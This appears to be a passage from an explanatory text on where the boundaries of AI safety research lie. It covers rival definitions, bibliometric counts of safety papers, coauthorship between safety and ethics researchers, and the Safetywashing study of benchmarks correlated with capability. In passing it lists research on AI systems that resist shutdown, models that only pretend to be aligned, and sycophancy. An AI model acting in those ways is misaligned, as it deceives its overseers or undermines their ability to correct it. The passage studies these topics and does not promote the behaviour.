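Vague boundaries matter less for a research field than for a statute, because a journal that publishes a paper on regression under the wrong heading doesn't risk a fine of 7% of its turnover. They matter more when a funder restricts grants to "AI", because researchers then have a reason to use a neural network where a simpler formula would do.

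### Power, legitimacy and justice

Some of the work that critics of AI care about most addresses objections other than harm. Suppose a minister installs an AI system to decide benefit claims without legal authority to do so. The system decides every claim correctly and pays on time. Nobody is poorer or sicker as a result, but the claimants could still object that the minister had no right to hand the decisions to a machine.

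Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that questions about power and legitimacy mostly fall outside the Safety Conception. They use this to show that their definition isn't trivial, since it excludes a good deal of ethical research on AI. They also exclude work whose main aim is justice for people an AI system has already harmed, and optimistic work on how AI might help people flourish, for example through new forms of political representation.

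Another of their examples is algorithmic recourse, which means telling people what would have changed a decision about them. The bank's formula gave an applicant 580 points when she needed 600. An explanation from recourse research might be that she would have got the loan with an income of €40,000 instead of €30,000. This is useful to her, and she may be entitled to it. But it doesn't show whether the formula is any good, so it doesn't necessarily help anyone prevent harm to the next applicant.

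Harding and Kirk-Giannini are less clear about power. Early in their paper they list the private concentration of power among the topics that clearly belong to AI safety, but later they say that questions about power are not naturally questions about reducing harm. The two statements are compatible if the field includes research on stopping a company from abusing its power, but not research on what would make that power legitimate.

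Their best reply to researchers whose work is excluded is that a project can belong to more than one field, and that AI safety is not the only worthwhile field. This is true, but it fits badly with their argument from purpose B, which relies on the claim that a field's boundaries affect whom politicians consult. If that is a reason not to exclude researchers on bias, it is also a reason not to exclude researchers on legitimacy. They could avoid the problem by counting illegitimate power as a harm in itself. But if every wrong counts as a harm, the Safety Conception includes nearly all ethical research on AI, and they lose their evidence that the conception isn't trivial.

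### Would a broad field neglect the worst outcomes?

People who fear extinction worry that, in practice, the Safety Conception might let everyday problems crowd out the largest one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority. If such work reduces harm more than other work does, a community that ranks projects on merit will still put it first. They suspect that it does not, in which case giving it less money would make people safer.

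The reply is logically sound, but it only helps if someone can estimate merit well enough. Suppose one project is certain to save 1,000 lives and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a billion deaths. The second would save 100,000 lives on average, so it should come first. If its chance were 1 in 10 million, it would save only 100 on average and should come second. Nobody can measure such a probability, and a cautious committee will tend to prefer the project with figures it can check.

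Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that work on existing systems is much easier to assess. They use this to argue against the Catastrophic Conception, but it also gives its supporters a reason to worry, because research on catastrophe could lose out for lack of evidence even if it had more merit. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a related "evidence dilemma" about emerging risks. Early precautions may prove unnecessary, but waiting for clear evidence can leave society unprepared.

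A funder could protect work on catastrophic risks by reserving part of its budget for it, without narrowing the definition of the field. Some evidence also suggests that a broad definition does not push such work out. *Artificial Intelligence: Approaches To Safety* (D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defines AI safety as mitigating the harms that AI systems cause, and the approaches it reviews include supervising systems more capable than their designers and building systems that will not resist being shut down. One review by a supporter of the broad definition proves little, but it is consistent with what he recommends.

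A broad definition of AI safety may also have political drawbacks. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* argues that the Trump administration and technology companies have used the association between AI safety and "wokeness" to dismiss widely held fears about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. It attributes this association to early safety work on language models, in which racial and gender bias were major targets. On this account, fears about extinction are easier to dismiss because work on bias is also called AI safety. Changing the definition might not help, though, since opponents of regulation could find another reason to dismiss these fears.

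Fearnley and Habli warn that if everything is a safety issue, the concept becomes "operationally meaningless". They think some division between safety, ethics and governance may be worth keeping, even an imperfect one, because it helps people decide who is responsible for what and which methods suit each problem. The Safety Conception leaves room for such divisions inside the field, just as medicine includes both surgery and psychiatry but has different specialists for each.

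### Doing without a single criterion

All three conceptions assume that one test can decide what belongs to AI safety. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted that every concept works this way, and his main example was games. No single feature makes chess, football and a child throwing a ball at a wall all games, but overlapping similarities link them, as they do members of a family.

Work in AI safety may share a **family resemblance**. Typical features could include the aim of preventing harm, a concern with very capable systems, the use of tests or formal proofs, and a shared literature. Research on adversarial robustness often has all four. The theory of instrumental convergence lacks tests, and research on hiring bias usually lacks the concern with very capable systems, but both have enough in common with the rest to belong.

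The resemblance test describes how people use the term better than any of the three conceptions. But it can't settle hard cases, because nothing determines how many similarities are enough. It also favours whatever the field already does. If AI safety researchers have ignored artists for years, work on artists' rights will have little in common with accepted examples, so the test will exclude it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini wanted a concept that could show when the field was wrong to leave something out.

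A more pessimistic view is that AI safety is an **essentially contested concept**. W. B. Gallie introduced the term in his 1956 paper *Essentially Contested Concepts* for ideas such as art and democracy, whose proper use people dispute endlessly, with respectable arguments on every side. Such a concept expresses approval of something complex, and people weigh its parts differently. For example, one person may call a country democratic because it holds fair elections, while another judges it by how equally its citizens share power.

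Parts of Gallie's account fit AI safety well. "Safe" is a term of approval, safety has several parts, and each side knows that others use the word differently. But Gallie also required the rivals to acknowledge a common original example, so that they could be said to disagree about the same thing. AI safety has no obvious shared example. Some people start from the nuclear engineer's safety case, and others from early writing about superintelligence. By Gallie's test, they may simply be using one name for two subjects. If so, they would do better to find a second name than to keep arguing.

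If AI safety is an essentially contested concept, people cannot expect a final answer about which research belongs to it. They may become somewhat more tolerant, since each side can regard the other as reasonable. But a funder with a deadline still has to decide whether a study of hiring software is eligible for AI safety funding.

The remaining option is to use **separate definitions** for research, funding and law.

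| Use | What the definition has to settle | A project on bias in hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Does the project aim to prevent harm from AI? | Belongs to the field |
| Funding | How much harm is it likely to prevent for the money? | Gets a grant if it does better than its competitors |
| Law | Does a product have features that an inspector can check? | The law applies to the software, whatever the project's aims |

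This arrangement solves several of the problems above. The Safety Conception can determine who belongs to the field without also ranking projects. A funder can support the games company's accidental discovery, and a legislature can write a narrow law on catastrophic risk without implying that research on bias is not AI safety.

With three definitions of AI safety in use, people would lose a shared meaning. A company could meet a legal standard that covers only catastrophic risk and then advertise its model as "safe" to employers who are worried about discrimination. The definitions would also affect one another, because a minister who asks for an AI safety expert is unlikely to specify which definition she means. Fearnley and Habli ask researchers, practitioners and policymakers to be explicit about what they mean by safety, but with three definitions they would have to do so every time one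 group spoke to another.

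## What do studies of the field show about where its boundary lies?

A funder who can't get an agreed definition of AI safety could look at what researchers publish under that name. Several teams have counted these papers, and their totals range from a few hundred to tens of thousands, mainly because each team first had to decide for itself what counted as AI safety.

### Two counts of one field

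The largest counts come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The observatory counts research as AI safety if the work focuses on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. Staff at the center applied this rule to a sample of articles. The observatory then trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on their decisions and applied it to the English-language AI articles in its database.

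The rule covers robustness, explainability, alignment and unwanted bias. It leaves out moral arguments about what fairness means, most research on privacy, and effects that are too indirect, such as the possibility that AI will eventually destabilise some governments. Research agendas do not normally count as AI safety research either, so the Singapore Consensus would probably not qualify.

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that researchers published about 30,000 AI safety articles between 2017 and 2022. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023 and found that output grew by 312% over that period. Both put AI safety at about 2% of all AI research. ETO's definition is deliberately broad, so research on catastrophic risk alone probably makes up well below 2%.

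These estimates can change even when the research has not. About 30% of the 45,000 articles, or roughly 13,500, had an author at an American organisation. ETO's Research Almanac later listed only 11,829 such articles for 2019 to 2024. The later count replaces 2018 with 2024, which should have raised the total, because the almanac reports that American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. The underlying data or the classifier probably changed between editions. ETO asks readers to treat all its AI safety figures as estimates.

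Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, counted far fewer papers. They wanted to check the common view that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. In November 2023 they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI or machine learning that used a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. The search found 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by starting from 11 influential papers and following the citations. They then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give the need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow use, leaving 383 papers.

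The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that performs badly because some of its training examples are mislabelled. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which includes the few papers directly about existential risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology, and that the field should welcome people with different motives.

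Their choice of search terms made this result more likely. Statisticians have long used "robust" for methods that cope with bad data, so a search for the word will find many papers about noise. The review also left out most preprints, company research, and online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Catastrophic risk is a common topic in these sources. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these gaps. The review shows that many researchers publish peer-reviewed work on ordinary failures and describe it as safety, but it cannot show what share of the whole field they make up.

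### Changing the search

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* shows how much the size of a field depends on the filter used to select its papers. For the study, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. About 11,800 papers, or 12%, contained at least one keyword.

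Some of the keywords, such as "testing", "validation" and "transparency", appear in all kinds of research. In a trial on papers that Roytburg and Miller had sorted by hand, the keywords' false positive rate was 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. They therefore had a language model read each title and abstract and reject papers whose main topic was something else. This left 6,442 papers, about 6% of the total. This second filter removed two thirds of the papers the keywords had found at language-processing conferences, but less than 2% of those from ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

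Adding new sources can also change what the field appears to be about. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) added 1,397 papers to the 383 in their earlier review, using the same exclusion rules. The new papers came from 35 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood Research, and from some individual researchers. "System misspecification", which includes poor modelling choices and misleading benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), replaced noise as the most common risk. The examples now included sycophancy, AI-assisted coups and models that only pretend to be aligned.

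The new sources were one of several causes, since the second search ran until July 2025 and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had revised their list of risks and allowed each paper up to three. But a funder who read only the 2025 review would think of AI safety as a branch of reliability engineering, and one who read only the 2026 paper would be less likely to.

| Study | Where it looked | What it included | Papers |
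|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, 2018–2023 | English-language AI articles in a large database | Work on making AI do its intended job with few side effects | About 45,000 |
| *AI Safety for Everyone* | Two research databases, plus citations from 11 papers | Papers with safety terms and a safety motive | 383 |
| *Mind the Gap!* | 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | Papers that passed a keyword search and a language model's check | 6,442 on safety or ethics, of which 2,874 purely on safety |
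| *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* | The 383 papers, plus 35 organisations and some individuals | Papers that passed the 2025 exclusion rules | 1,780 on safety |

### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

Roytburg and Miller studied whether people who work on AI safety write papers with people who work on AI ethics. They classified a paper as purely safety if it matched only safety keywords, purely ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed if it matched both. They classified authors the same way, based on their papers. They then mapped coauthorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

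*Mind the Gap!* reports that 83.1% of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics. The figure would be roughly half if specialists chose partners without regard to field, so the separation between specialists is real.

However, the figure leaves out the 2,328 mixed authors, who make up more than half of the network. The study reports that 73.5% of safety specialists' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics specialists' were with their own side, and these numbers produce 83.1% only if collaborations with mixed authors are excluded. For every 100 collaborations between a safety specialist and an ethics specialist, there would then be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, and 491 out of 591 is 83.1%. The study therefore shows that specialists seldom work with specialists from the other side, but it doesn't support Roytburg and Miller's claim that more than 80% of all collaborations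 stay on one side.

The mixed authors may not do much to connect the two fields either. "Interpretability" is on the safety list and "algorithmic audit" is on the ethics list, so someone who used interpretability to audit a hiring program would count as mixed even if they had never met a researcher from the other field.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors accounted for 58% of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety specialist to an ethics specialist. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the general shape of the network rather than from the split between safety and ethics.

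Their evidence on distance is somewhat better. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when labels were assigned at random. But only 15% of pairs of ethics specialists were that close, so they were even further from one another than from safety researchers.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* compares what AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about. Its ethics sample was 1,770 papers, the complete proceedings of two conferences, AIES and FAccT. Ethics researchers often invite the people affected by a system to help design it, which safety researchers almost never do. Both fields study poor benchmarks, weak governance and unexplained decisions, but often for different reasons. If the hospital's assistant recommended the wrong dose, an ethics researcher would typically want an explanation so that the patient could hold someone responsible,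 while a safety researcher would want to understand the model well enough to prevent the error.

The wording of safety papers has also moved closer to that of ethics papers. This could mean the fields are converging, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that AI writing tools may instead be making all papers sound alike.

Neither study can show where the line between safety and ethics lies, because the researchers had to choose one in advance. Roytburg and Miller used keywords to separate the two fields, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh relied mostly on where a paper came from. A paper on robustness presented at FAccT could therefore count as safety research in one study and ethics research in the other.

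### Boundary-work and community

Philosophers spent decades looking for a feature that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper, for instance, proposed that a theory is scientific only if evidence could prove it false. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, observed that other people draw the line every day without waiting for philosophers to find such a feature. For example, schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics.

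The sociologist Gieryn coined the term "boundary-work" for the way scientists publicly describe science to set it apart from its rivals. It helps them gain authority and jobs, deny both to people they consider pseudoscientists, and keep politicians out of their research.

One of Gieryn's examples is John Tyndall, a scientist in Victorian London who wanted more public support for science. When the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid, clergymen credited the nation's prayers. Tyndall backed a proposal, never carried out, for the country to pray for one hospital and compare its death rates before and after. He also had to distinguish science from engineering, because many Britons thought self-taught craftsmen had built the railways without science. Gieryn argues that scientists can present their work as empirical or theoretical, pure or applied, depending on which description best distinguishes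 it from the rival they face.

People in AI safety have also adjusted how they describe their work. Hendrycks, for example, played down existential risk in a 2021 paper because he expected academics to be unreceptive. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use Gieryn's term "boundary work" for the way each community decides who is doing "real" safety or "serious" ethics, which conferences carry prestige and which problems deserve funding.

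The idea of boundary-work explains why researchers care so much about a definition, but we can't use it to judge whether a particular boundary is good. Chemists gained jobs and money by keeping alchemists out of universities, and they were also right about alchemy. Likewise, someone who wants to keep bias research out of AI safety may be protecting a budget, or may believe the two subjects need different methods, or both.

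Ahmed and colleagues (2024) trace one community that formed around AI safety to ideas about existential risk and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. They describe four activities through which the community develops and spreads its ideas: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton that hosted a talk by Ahmed, notes that members now work across the technology industry, universities and policy organisations.

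A researcher can get a good idea of what counts as AI safety without being given a definition. For example, before publishing a paper, a student might read a forum post about AI and extinction, get career advice from people who share that concern, and win a prize for an essay on a problem they chose. An engineer who works on wrongly labelled data may never have met any of these people, but his paper could still be one of the 383 in the 2025 review.

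Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly says that researchers worried about existential risk have built their own intellectual ecosystem, and suggests that they may have lost some of academia's strengths by doing so.

Ahmed and colleagues describe these activities in detail but do not measure how many researchers each one brought in. They also chose not to examine in depth the parallel communities working on present-day harms. Their study is good evidence about the people most closely associated with the name "AI safety" but much weaker evidence about everyone who does safety work.

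### Safety research or just better AI?

AI safety also borders on capability research, which aims to make models better at their tasks. ETO separates the two by subject, leaving out papers that are only about making AI more accurate or efficient in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to separate them by measurement. They suspected that some benchmarks presented as measures of safety mostly measured capability, so a company could train a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety.

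They began with 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, such as school mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled the results so that every test had the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's rescaled result on one test, and each w is that test's weight. This one score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, scored 4.85, while the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

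Finally, they checked whether each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order as the capability score. A small invented example shows how this works.

| Model | Rank by capability | Rank on safety test X | Rank on safety test Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 2 |

For n models, the rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The squared differences add up to 2 for test X, so its correlation with capability is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For test Y they add up to 26, and the correlation is −0.3. The developer of model E could expect the model to rise on test X, but not on test Y, just by making it more capable.

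Ren and colleagues treated correlations with capability below 0.4 as low. Two benchmarks of alignment with human preferences had correlations well above that. MT-Bench, in which language models grade answers to 80 multi-turn questions using criteria based on human preferences, had a correlation of 0.787. Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, had a correlation of 0.621. The correlations with the amount of computation used in training were almost the same, at 0.798 and 0.615.

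For comparison, the average correlation between pairs of capability tests was 0.675. MT-Bench was therefore more closely correlated with general capability than the capability tests were, on average, with one another. Other safety benchmarks were not correlated with capability, and Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which ones these would be. They recommend reporting the correlation with capability for every new safety benchmark. For machine learning research, they define AI safety as a set of goals that can be empirically separated from general progress in capability.

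These figures are out of date. A correlation depends on the models compared, and these included Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are far weaker than the models of 2026. If nearly all current models scored close to the maximum on a test, for example, small differences in their order could produce a very different correlation. Anyone who wants to use the result today would have to recalculate it with current models.

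A safety benefit can be real even if it comes from greater capability. If a hospital's new model makes half as many dosing errors because it is better at reading patient records, patients are safer. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. But they think safety research should improve on what would have happened anyway, and companies already have plenty of reasons to make their models more capable.

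That is a good argument about where safety funding should go, but it makes for an odd definition of safety, because dosing errors would stop being a safety problem as soon as more capable models made fewer of them.

The method also can't show whether a particular safety technique works. If every developer adopted a training method that halved harmful answers, all the models could become safer without changing rank, and the correlation would stay the same. Even a correlation of 0.621 leaves about 60% of the variation in ranks unexplained, so two equally capable models could rank quite differently on Chatbot Arena.

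The two benchmarks are also easy to criticize, since many people would not regard a vote on which answer users prefer as a safety test. Ren and colleagues include such votes because many AI companies treat this kind of alignment as safety research, and their criticism of those companies is fair. They acknowledge that a low correlation with capability proves little by itself. A test of how often a model uses commas might have no correlation with capability and still not measure safety.

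If funders adopted this definition, they might have to exclude much of the research in the 2025 review. Its largest group of papers was about helping models perform accurately on messy data, and success at some of that work might correlate closely with general capability. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safety Conception, the same papers would belong to the field as long as they were meant to prevent harm.

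### Four ways of handling the divide

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways researchers deal with the tensions between AI safety and AI ethics, and see a risk in each.

| Approach | What people do | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other side | Personal attacks harden the division and drive away newcomers and people with mixed views |
| Disengagement | Avoid the subject, or insist that they only do technical work | Caricatures survive, and disputes about power and priorities stay unresolved |
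| Compartmentalised coexistence | Share conferences but work separately | Problems that concern both fields go unnoticed, and each field reinvents the other's ideas |
| Critical bridging | Work together on shared problems and say openly where they disagree | Compromise could weaken regulation or give companies cover, and some differences may be impossible to bridge |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer critical bridging, but they see some value in the alternatives. Confrontation can expose hidden assumptions if the critics have studied what they are criticising. Coexistence keeps both groups visible and can hold a coalition together.

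The hospital could easily end up with coexistence. A safety team might test whether the output filter stops dangerous doses, while an ethics team tests whether the model recommends the same treatment to patients of different ethnicities. The system could pass both tests even if the filter wrongly blocked correct answers more often for one group, because neither team had tested the filter for bias. *Mind the Gap!* recommends a shared benchmark that tests both whether a model resists attempts to get round its safeguards and whether it treats groups fairly, which might catch such problems.

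Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have good evidence that the two fields share problems, but much less that working on those problems would reduce the hostility, because they studied papers and not the people who wrote them. They acknowledge that private funding, lobbying and geopolitics may be the main causes of confrontation. If safety and ethics researchers are mostly competing for money, they could end up competing over shared problems too.
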